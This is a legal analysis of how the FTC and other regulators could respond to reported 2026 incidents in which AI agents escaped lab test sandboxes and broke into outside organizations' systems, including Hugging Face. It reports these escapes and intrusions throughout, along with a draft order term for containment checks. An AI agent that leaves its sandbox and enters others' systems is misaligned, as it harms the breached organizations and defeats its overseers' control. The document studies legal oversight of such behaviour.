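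The FTC's case over Amazon Prime relied partly on a 2010 statute about online subscriptions, which allows penalties for a first violation. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $1 billion in penalties and $1.5 billion in refunds. No similar statute or FTC rule covers how labs contain AI agents. The FTC's most obvious way to seek an immediate penalty from a lab is COPPA, the children's privacy law, but nothing public suggests that either lab broke it.

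DoNotPay and some other small AI companies paid the FTC, but only in settlements, where a company may agree to pay more than the FTC could have won in court.

### Refunds after *AMG*

For decades the FTC used Section 13(b) to get money as well as injunctions. Scott Tucker ran a payday lending business that, according to the FTC, deceived borrowers about what their loans would cost. A federal judge ordered him to stop and to pay $1.27 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021).

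Justice Breyer reasoned that an injunction controls future conduct and does not pay for past harm. Congress had also created a separate, conditional route to refunds in Section 19 of the FTC Act, two years after it passed Section 13(b). Those conditions would have been pointless if the FTC could get the same money under Section 13(b). The decision took away the agency's main way of recovering money for first-time violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Before *AMG*, the FTC recovered about $535,000 from Neovi, the online check company, under Section 13(b), but it couldn't use that section to do so today.

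Section 19 requires the FTC to win two cases, where one used to be enough. The FTC must first win a final administrative order. It must then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent", the standard in the U.S. Code's *Civil actions for violations of rules and cease and desist orders*. The FTC has three years from the conduct to begin the administrative case, so the deadline for the earliest of Anthropic's incidents, from April 2026, is April 2029.

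The "dishonest or fraudulent" standard makes a false safety claim much more expensive for a lab than a careless test. In *FTC v. Figgie International* (1993), the Ninth Circuit upheld refunds for buyers of heat detectors that the seller had promoted as life-saving fire alarms, although smoke detectors usually give an earlier warning. A lab that sold an agent as safe after its own tests had shown otherwise would be in a similar position. Anthropic's failure to check an internet connection looks more like a mistake. OpenAI's decision to resume testing after several warnings is worse, but a court could easily find it reckless but not dishonest.

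If the FTC met the standard, Section 19 would let a court compensate the hacked organizations, because it covers "other persons, partnerships, and corporations" as well as consumers. Hugging Face could therefore recover its cleanup costs even if the FTC had won the first case by proving injury to individual users. The court could not add punitive damages.

### Penalties for breaking an order

Once an FTC order is final, a company that breaks it owes up to $53,088 per violation. The statute still says $10,000, but the FTC adjusts that figure for inflation and lists the current amount in the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). The maximum normally rises every January, but it did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the October 2025 price data, according to the White House budget director's memo to agencies, *Cancellation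 of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (Vought, 2026).

If a company continuously fails to obey an order, each day counts as a separate violation. Suppose a consent order requires a lab to hire an outside assessor by a certain date, and the lab does so 30 days late. The maximum penalty is:

30 days × $53,088 per day = $1,592,640

That is a trivial sum for a company planning to raise around $60 billion. Penalties become large when a court counts each message, customer or test as a separate violation. In the 1970s Reader's Digest broke a consent order by mailing almost 18 million promotions that looked like checks or bonds. The Third Circuit agreed in 1981 that each mailing was a violation. The company paid only $1.75 million, or about ten cents a letter, because judges can set penalties far below the maximum.

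Facebook's case shows how much breaking an FTC order can cost. In 2012 the company accepted an order over FTC claims that it had deceived users about their privacy, and paid nothing. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken that order, including by letting apps collect data from users' friends despite their privacy settings. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, then the largest privacy penalty any regulator had obtained. The maximum at the time was $42,530 per violation, or per day for a continuing one, so a single violation that lasted the seven years between the two settlements would have cost at most about $108 million. Facebook's potential penalty was far larger because the FTC could count violations across a huge number of users.

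The FTC has not announced an order against OpenAI or Anthropic, so neither is in Facebook's position. But its investigation reportedly covers the whole industry, and Google and Meta (Facebook's parent company) already have privacy orders from earlier cases. If either company had misled users about the privacy of an AI product, the FTC could seek penalties without having to win a first case.

### The notice-of-penalty-offenses route

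The FTC can sometimes collect penalties from a company that has never had an order against it. The FTC must already have ruled in a contested administrative case that a practice is illegal, and the company must later engage in that practice with "actual knowledge" that it is unlawful. To establish that knowledge, the FTC sends the company a notice describing its earlier rulings. The FTC tells recipients that it is not accusing them of wrongdoing by sending the notice.

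In April 2023 the FTC sent a notice about unsupported product claims to 670 companies that market health-related products, according to Venable's *New Notice of Penalty Offenses* (2023). The notice also covered safety claims, so the FTC could send a similar notice to AI labs. A lab that then advertised an agent as safe without evidence would risk a penalty for each violation. The lab could argue that rulings about pills and diet products gave no guidance on testing software, and it would be entitled to a fresh trial on the facts.

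The FTC can't use this route to collect penalties for the 2026 break-ins. It has no ruling on runaway agents from a contested case, and a consent order doesn't qualify. A notice would also apply only to what a lab did after receiving it. But if the FTC won an administrative case against OpenAI, it could send the decision to every other lab and seek penalties from any that later engaged in the same practice. That gives the agency a reason to litigate one case to the end, even though a settlement would be quicker.

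### What an order against a lab could require

The easiest terms to write into an order would cover advertising. They could ban unsupported safety claims and require a lab to correct the ones it had made. In 1977 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order that made Listerine's manufacturer state, in about $10 million of future advertising, that the mouthwash would not help prevent colds. An order could similarly require a lab to write to business customers and withdraw a claim that its agents ran in isolated environments.

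An order could also require a security program and outside assessments, as the FTC's settlement with Wyndham did. The FTC's order against LabMD would have required the company to put a named employee in charge of its security program, list its risks and test its safeguards. An independent professional would have assessed the program after 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. A lab's assessor would need to understand AI agents as well as network security. Few organizations understand both, and some of them already work for the labs. Irregular, for example, would have a conflict of interest in assessing test environments it had run.

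Incident reports might be more useful than assessments every two years, which is a long time in AI. Facebook's 2019 settlement required the company to report an incident affecting the data of 500 or more users within 30 days of discovering it. OpenAI's staff noticed unauthorized activity in late May 2026. Under a similar duty for sandbox escapes, OpenAI would have had to report it by about the end of June, before the Hugging Face break-in. But a company can report only the incidents it detects. Anthropic did not find its April incidents until late July, so it could not have reported them sooner.

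The most severe term of an FTC order would be algorithmic deletion, which requires a company to destroy models or algorithms built with improperly obtained data. The FTC's 2021 order against Everalbum covered algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, so the company could not keep an algorithm by arguing that most of its training data was legitimate.

Rite Aid, a drugstore chain, accepted a similar term in 2023. It had used facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed customers, searched them or publicly accused them. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security purposes for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. Because the complaint was about unfairness, the case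 is a useful precedent for harm caused by a faulty AI system.

Read literally, the words "in whole or in part" could require a frontier lab to destroy a very expensive model because its training set included a few thousand private chats. A court would probably reject such an order, because the Supreme Court held in *Jacob Siegel v. FTC* (1946) that an order must have a reasonable relation to the unlawful practice. A more proportionate order would require the lab to delete the chats and leave them out of its next model's training set, or to destroy only a version fine-tuned on them. Everalbum and Rite Aid both settled, so neither case tested whether the FTC can impose deletion on a company that objects.

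Deletion would make sense only for private data the agents copied and for any later model a lab trained on those copies. It would do little about the break-ins, because the models did not gain the ability to attack Hugging Face by training on data stolen from it.

### Why LabMD's order failed

A lab that wanted to fight an order could start with *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), in which the Eleventh Circuit ruled for LabMD in an opinion by Judge Tjoflat. LabMD had exposed its patients' details through LimeWire, a music-sharing program that the billing manager had on her work computer against company policy. The FTC ordered LabMD to adopt a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

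The court assumed that LabMD's poor security was unfair but refused to enforce the order. It imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD had left out some measure, which the judge called "x". The FTC's expert would testify that any reasonable program includes x, LabMD's expert would disagree, and the court could not use the order to decide who was right. If the court sided with the FTC, it would be adding a requirement to the order. The agency could then come back for "y" and "z", until the court was effectively running the company.

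The judges thought a narrower order might have survived. The FTC could have addressed what went wrong by ordering LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs.

The Eleventh Circuit covers only Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but a company can appeal an FTC order in any circuit where it does business. OpenAI and Anthropic have customers nationwide, so either could choose the court that ruled for LabMD. A company that settles gives up this appeal, but if the FTC later sought penalties, the company could still argue that the order was too vague to enforce. Since *LabMD*, the FTC has written more detailed security orders that require specific measures such as encryption and annual employee training.

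### Two draft terms for agent testing

The difference is easy to see in two invented terms. The first would probably fail under *LabMD*:

> The company shall maintain reasonable safeguards to keep AI agents within their authorized scope during testing.

Experts could argue forever about which safeguards are reasonable, and "authorized scope" is no clearer. The second has a much better chance:

> Before any test of an agent's ability to attack computers, an employee who did not build the test environment shall try to connect from it to five outside addresses and record the results. If any attempt succeeds, the company shall not start the test. If the company learns that an agent has reached an outside address during a test, it shall stop the test within 15 minutes. It shall not resume testing in that environment until its head of security has recorded the cause in writing.

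A judge could decide from the records whether a lab had obeyed this. The connection check would have caught Anthropic's error before the first test, but not OpenAI's, because OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. The duty to stop and find the cause would still have applied as soon as OpenAI learned in May that its agents had reached the internet.

Specific terms also have drawbacks. A lab could follow this one exactly and still be careless about everything it doesn't cover, including whether anyone is watching for alerts. The term could also be obsolete in three years. The FTC can reopen an order if circumstances change, and it must answer a company's request to do so within 120 days.

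The wording would also determine the possible penalty. Suppose a lab under the second term ran 141,006 attack tests, as many as Anthropic reviewed, and skipped the connection check before every one. At $53,088 per violation, the maximum would be about $7.5 billion. If the order had instead forbidden agents to enter outsiders' systems, the maximum for the six runs in which Anthropic's models did so would be $318,528. A judge would almost certainly impose much less than $7.5 billion, but a lab's lawyers would negotiate hard over which wording went into a settlement.

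### Whether the FTC could block a model's release

The FTC does not approve products before companies sell them, so a lab doesn't need its permission to release a model. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI delayed its newest model over safety concerns in the week the FTC confirmed its investigation, but no reporting suggests that the agency ordered the delay.

To stop a release, the FTC would have to sue under Section 13(b) and show that the release itself was about to violate the law. The judge would consider how likely the FTC was to win in the end and how an injunction would affect each side and the public. If the injunction was meant to last only until an administrative case ended, the FTC would have to file the complaint in that case within 20 days, or sooner if the judge ordered it.

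General fears about powerful AI would not be enough to sue under Section 13(b). The Third Circuit wrote in *Shire* that the section does not address "hypothetical conduct" (quoted in Troutman's *Third Circuit Affirms Limit on FTC's Authority to Sue in Federal Court*). The FTC would also have to meet the unfairness test before anyone had used the product, so it would have to predict both the injury and the benefits. A useful general-purpose model would have very large benefits to weigh against the injury.

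The FTC might win an injunction against a release if a lab had announced a date for releasing an agent, the lab's own tests showed that the agent often broke into other systems during ordinary office work, and the lab had neither fixed the problem nor planned to warn customers. Even then, a judge would probably rather require a fix or a warning than ban the model. An injunction against a dangerous testing method would be easier to get than one against a release, because the FTC could point to break-ins that had already happened and the lab could keep selling its products.

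A lab could also agree to limits on its releases in a consent order. Facebook agreed in 2019 to review the privacy risks of new products before launching them, and Rite Aid agreed to stop using any biometric system whose risks it could not control. An order could bar a lab from releasing an agent until it had run certain tests and fixed certain failures. The lab would still decide when to release its models, but it would risk penalties if it skipped a required test or fix.

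## Whether existing law is enough without a new statute

Congress could give a federal agency powers that the FTC lacks, such as examining a model before its release or fining a lab for its first serious accident. The Trump administration thinks it is too early to write such a statute.

### The case for trying existing law first

At the Reuters conference in Austin on 25 September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson made the administration's case that this was not the time for new laws, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. He said officials might consider new powers once they had concluded that product liability and consumer protection law were insufficient, but even then they shouldn't listen only to established companies about which rules to write. President Trump has also rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown, and his officials have repeatedly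 said that existing laws apply to AI.

The worry about established companies is that they can pay the costs of complying with a new statute more easily than smaller competitors can. Suppose a statute required $20 million of testing for every new model. Anthropic could easily pay that, but a start-up with $40 million might give up. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

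Ferguson has also questioned the sincerity of labs that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree to limit AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Antitrust law normally forbids such agreements between rivals. The FTC may also become stricter about competition, since Commissioner Mark Meador wants it to use its power over "unfair methods of competition", the other half of Section 5, much more (Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority*).

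But the labs' two requests are compatible. A lab that sincerely wanted to slow down would lose customers if it did so alone, so it would have good reason to want both a rule that binds everyone and permission to coordinate until one exists. A rule can also be good even if the company proposing it has selfish motives.

The administration is also relying on product liability, the branch of state law that lets people sue over injuries from defective products. It fills one gap in Section 5, because bystanders can sue as well as buyers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against Character Technologies over her son's suicide, treating the company's chatbot app as a product.

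Product liability would be less useful to Hugging Face. It generally covers physical injury and damage to property, and courts are reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses even when a company was careless. In 2019 California's highest court refused compensation to businesses that had lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Hugging Face would have to show that the break-in damaged its property and didn't just cost it money. It would also struggle to prove that OpenAI's research prototype was a defective product, because OpenAI never sold it.

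### From the AI Action Plan to a proposed policy statement

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, called this a clear rejection of the federal effort. In its AI Action Plan three weeks later, the White House told the FTC to review its past AI cases, which led to the end of the Rytr order.

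Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, directed the FTC to issue a statement on how Section 5 applies to AI models and when it overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The Senate had refused to pass a statute overriding state AI laws, and Trump was trying to achieve part of that by executive action.

The order gave the FTC 90 days, which ran out in March 2026. The FTC did not publish its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) until July, and then only as a proposal. The FTC announced that its commissioners had approved publication 2–0. The agency stopped taking comments on 31 July and began processing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026). It has not announced a final version.

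The proposal is about ideology and accuracy, not security. As Arnold & Porter explained, it does not even cover ordinary hallucinations, meaning false outputs caused by technical limits, unless a company misrepresents how often they occur. Labs therefore still have no FTC guidance on how securely to contain an agent during a test. Publishing that guidance would be an easy way to make existing law work better. The FTC's 2007 guide to data security helped it defeat Wyndham's fair-notice argument.

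Colorado's AI law is the FTC's main example of a state law that may conflict with Section 5. In May 2026 the state replaced its broad law with a lighter one focused on disclosure, but the FTC suggested that federal law may override even this version, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The FTC reasons that a developer worried about liability for discrimination may quietly alter its model's answers, which could deceive users. But few state AI laws require deception, and a developer can usually obey them and tell users what it has changed, so most of these laws would probably survive the FTC's argument.

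Civil liberties groups objected to the proposal on free speech grounds. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth and that the FTC should return to protecting consumers. The ACLU (2026) pointed out that people use AI models for many purposes, some of which the First Amendment protects. The FTC would probably reply that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

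In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) complained that the FTC had not identified a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. He compared the proposal to the FTC's 1978 plan to limit television advertising of sugary food to children. Congress responded in 1980 by barring the agency from using unfairness as a basis for rules on children's advertising. If the FTC stretches Section 5 to cover AI, Congress could take away some of its existing power in the same way.

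### Harm that arrives before the law does

The main argument for a new statute is that Section 5 usually operates too late. Under Section 5, a lab does not have to test a model before releasing it or report a dangerous incident unless an FTC order already requires it. The FTC can act against a practice that is only "likely" to cause injury, but it has to learn of the practice first.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compares making companies pay for the harm they cause with setting safety rules in advance. Liability works well if companies understand the dangers better than a regulator would, and it saves the expense of supervising companies that never hurt anyone. Rules in advance work better if a company couldn't afford to pay for all the harm it might cause, or might never be sued.

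Frontier labs know far more about their models than FTC staff do, which favors relying on liability. But their victims may never find out what happened, which weakens the case for it. For example, two of the organizations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the intrusion.

The limit on what a company can pay matters most for catastrophes. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab is worth $100 billion, its next model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a $2 billion precaution would remove the danger. The precaution would prevent $10 billion of expected damage, but the lab can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion and liability alone would not justify the spending.

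- Expected damage to everyone: 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion
- Expected loss to the lab: 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

The precaution would prevent expected damage worth five times its cost. But the lab can't lose more than it is worth, so it would save money by skipping the precaution. Larger damages awards wouldn't change this, since the lab is already risking everything it has, but a rule requiring the precaution would.

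Labs have other reasons to be careful, including their reputations and their employees' safety, but Section 5 adds little financial pressure in this situation. The FTC usually can't collect a penalty for a first violation, and after a catastrophe there might not be a functioning company to put under an order.

The statute's focus on consumers creates another gap. If an agent damaged a foreign ministry's computers or helped someone make a weapon, the FTC would have to find injured consumers before it could call the lab's conduct unfair. After a large disaster it could probably find them, but its case would cover only a small part of what went wrong.

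Ferguson would presumably answer that these dangers are speculative, and that legislators who regulate a technology before they understand it often regulate the wrong thing. That is a fair objection to a long list of technical requirements, but a weaker one to a duty to report escapes from a sandbox, because those reports would help officials find out whether the larger dangers are real.

### Europe's AI Act and the American bills

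The European Union wrote rules in advance, an approach Ferguson rejects. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level that frontier models exceed. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026.

| | Section 5 | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
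|---|---|---|
| Tests | None required | The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report without an order | The developer must report them without undue delay |
| Information | CIDs for documents, objects, answers and testimony | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself |
| Removing a model from sale | The FTC has to obtain an injunction or an order | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
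| First violation | Usually no penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU AI Act might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because it doesn't generally apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI's unreleased prototype carried out most of the attack, though the Commission could point out that a commercial model also took part. European lawmakers wrote the Act mainly for products, so it fits an accident inside a laboratory only slightly better than Section 5 does.

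California's frontier AI law has a similar weakness. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI would not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in unless another part of the definition applied. A new federal statute could easily have the same weakness.

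In March 2026 Trump presented his own legislative framework. It covered children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). That list does not include testing frontier models. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has a section on deploying frontier models securely, which instructs the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security. A president can direct agencies this way, but he needs statutory authority to impose a binding testing duty on private companies.

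Some members of Congress want to go further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing program in the Energy Department. A developer that released an advanced system without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley, would let people sue AI developers under a federal product liability law. It is closer to Ferguson's approach because it relies on lawsuits after harm, but it would settle the argument over whether software is a product. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

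Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which it circulated confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported that under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a license. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

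The draft gives some support to Ferguson's suspicion that labs want rules that suit them, particularly because it would also override some state laws. (Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.) Still, the draft would improve on Section 5 in one respect, by letting the government go to court over a catastrophic risk without presenting it as an injury to consumers.

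### Major questions and *Loper Bright*

Labs could argue that the FTC is using an old statute to do something that requires a new one from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could not rely on a rarely used part of the Clean Air Act to move the country's power plants away from coal. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides something of vast economic and political significance. The Court is especially suspicious when an agency claims a large new power based on old statutory wording.

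The doctrine can also restrain a Republican administration. In February 2026 the Court ruled that a 1977 emergency powers statute did not allow Trump to impose tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

A lab would say that Congress was thinking of false advertisements for patent medicines in 1938, not of control over the most valuable technology in the economy, and that it has since considered many AI bills without giving the FTC this job. The lab could also quote Ferguson's 2024 dissent from an FTC rule against most noncompete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival. He based his dissent partly on the major questions doctrine. A judge in Texas set that rule aside, and the FTC, with Ferguson as chairman, gave up its appeal in September 2025.

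If the FTC sues over a particular advertisement or break-in, it has a good reply to an objection based on the major questions doctrine. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine against broad rules and programs, not to stop an agency from applying a general statute to one company's conduct. Congress deliberately wrote Section 5 in general terms, and its 1994 definition confirmed the FTC's power over unfair practices. The FTC has also brought data security cases for decades, so punishing careless containment would not be a sudden expansion of its authority.

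That reply wouldn't protect an attempt to license models. If the FTC required every lab to pass a government test before releasing anything, it would be making the kind of decision that the doctrine reserves for Congress. Using one lab's consent order as an unofficial rule for the whole industry would be legally safer, because that lab would have agreed to the order, but the order wouldn't bind other labs.

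*Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, is a smaller obstacle. It would matter most where the FTC's case depends on a disputed reading of Section 5, such as whether a hacked business counts as a consumer or whether "likely" injury includes an improbable disaster. Judges may still find the FTC's view persuasive, especially if the agency has held it for a long time, so its 1980 statement on unfairness would carry more weight than a policy statement from 2026.

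*Loper Bright* leaves the FTC two advantages. The Court acknowledged that Congress sometimes uses broad words to give an agency discretion, and judges then check only that the agency has stayed within its limits. "Unfair" is plausibly one of those words, although the 1994 definition narrowed it considerably. The decision also didn't change how courts review findings of fact, so a court would still have to accept a well-supported finding that a lab had ignored warnings.

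### Presidential control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Before 2026 the FTC's structure offered some protection against political enforcement. Five commissioners served seven-year terms, no more than three could belong to one party, and a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and didn't accuse them of any of these failings.

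Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a Supreme Court decision about an earlier president's removal of an FTC commissioner. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates businesses and files lawsuits for the United States, so the president must be able to control the people who use that power, including by firing them at will. Trump said the decision was "greatly increasing Presidential Power", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*.

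*Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president tell FTC commissioners to investigate a lab or leave it alone, and dismiss any who refuse, but it did not change what Section 5 prohibits or what the FTC has to prove. The majority saw the president's control as accountability, because voters know whom to blame. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the decision upset more than a century of law and practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

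Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers if it had known that presidents would control them. A lab could use his point to argue for a narrow reading of Section 5. That argument probably wouldn't succeed on its own, because judges would have to narrow the statute based on a later ruling about a different provision.

Ferguson's second job, as a leader of the Super Intelligence Force, makes the problem more visible. Trump announced the group days after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He chose Ferguson to lead it with Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that the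 group has no statutory authority. It can't fine a lab that ignores its demands, but Ferguson runs the FTC, which can investigate the lab.

The Force's first known dispute was with Anthropic. In the week before the FTC's October demands, the group issued its industry-wide order on reporting incidents in response to what Curi reported as Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. No public evidence shows that this dispute influenced the FTC, which also sent demands to OpenAI. But Anthropic could reasonably wonder whether Ferguson would separate a disagreement with the White House from a violation of Section 5.

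The government is also a customer of AI companies. The White House said that in May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight of them to use their systems on its classified networks. An administration could go easy on a supplier it depends on, or use an investigation as leverage in a contract dispute. There is no evidence of either here, but an FTC whose members a president couldn't fire would have been better able to resist pressure to do either.

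Existing law gives companies some protection against commissioners who prejudge their cases, especially in the FTC's own hearings, where the commissioners act as judges on appeal. In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), the federal appeals court in Washington threw out a decision against a chain of schools because the FTC's chairman had publicly criticized advertising like theirs while their case was before him. The court asked whether a disinterested observer might conclude that he had already made up his mind.

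Ferguson's comparison of agents to hammers could also be used to seek his disqualification, although general opinions about the law don't normally disqualify a commissioner. Remarks about what happened in OpenAI's or Anthropic's tests would be riskier. Only two commissioners voted on the July proposal, so losing Ferguson could leave one commissioner to decide an appeal. The FTC could avoid this problem by suing in federal court, where Ferguson would have no part in the decision. A lab that suspected political motives could still bring a retaliation claim like Media Matters', but it would need evidence.

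Presidential control also makes policy less stable. The Rytr order did not survive a change of president, and Ferguson's approach to agents might not survive the next one, whereas only Congress can repeal a statute. The Congressional Research Service noted that Congress could reduce the president's influence by requiring a minimum number of commissioners or a supermajority before the FTC acts. Either change would slow the agency down, and a president could veto it.

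### What state and private lawsuits can add

State attorneys general don't work for the president, so they can sue a lab even if the White House doesn't want the FTC to act against it. Early in 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies in the first state case against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that in June a coalition of attorneys general was also seeking information from OpenAI on a wide range of topics.

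Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while hiding its risks, failed to warn users about self-harm and violence, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. It wants an injunction, damages, restitution, civil penalties and OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

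Florida can seek penalties, which the FTC can't get in a first case under Section 5. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reported that the state's consumer statute allows up to $10,000 per violation. The penalties apply if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 misled Floridians, the maximum would be $1 billion. Florida has also sued for negligence and under product liability law, which the FTC can't do.

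The FTC needs a current or imminent violation to get an injunction in federal court. Florida, which requested a temporary injunction on 28 September, can also sue over conduct that has ended, because its statute covers anyone who "has violated" it. To get an order before trial, the state would still have to persuade a judge that waiting would do harm. Any order would protect Floridians first, although OpenAI might find it simpler to change ChatGPT for everyone.

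The states that sued OpenAI on 14 October also rely on consumer protection laws, most of which allow penalties for a first violation. Each state can enforce only its own law, but together they have much more bargaining power than one state. In 1997 the FTC accused the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds of unfairly using its cartoon camel to appeal to children. The following year, 46 states reached a settlement with Reynolds and other cigarette makers that banned cartoons in cigarette advertising and required the companies to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. The FTC then dropped its case because the states had got what it wanted.

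The FTC's theory about state AI laws probably won't help OpenAI in these cases. The states accuse the company of misleading consumers, which Section 5 also forbids, so it can obey both laws by telling the truth. The states' complaints are mainly about what ChatGPT said to users and how OpenAI advertised it, so even a complete victory for the states might not change how labs contain agents during tests.

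Private parties can't sue under Section 5, but California's Unfair Competition Law lets them challenge unfair business practices. The wording of the complaint in the private suit over Hugging Face suggests that the public interest group is relying on that law. Unlike the FTC, the group doesn't answer to the president, and it can continue its suit if the agency closes its investigation. It could also obtain OpenAI's internal records and make some of them public in court, while the FTC has to keep most of what it collects confidential.

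If the group is using the California law, it must show that it lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and an organization that merely objects to OpenAI's conduct has no such loss. Private plaintiffs can also get only injunctions and the return of money or property under that law, not damages. Hugging Face paid for the cleanup, so it could show a loss much more easily, but it would need a different claim to recover that cost, such as negligence or interference with its computers.
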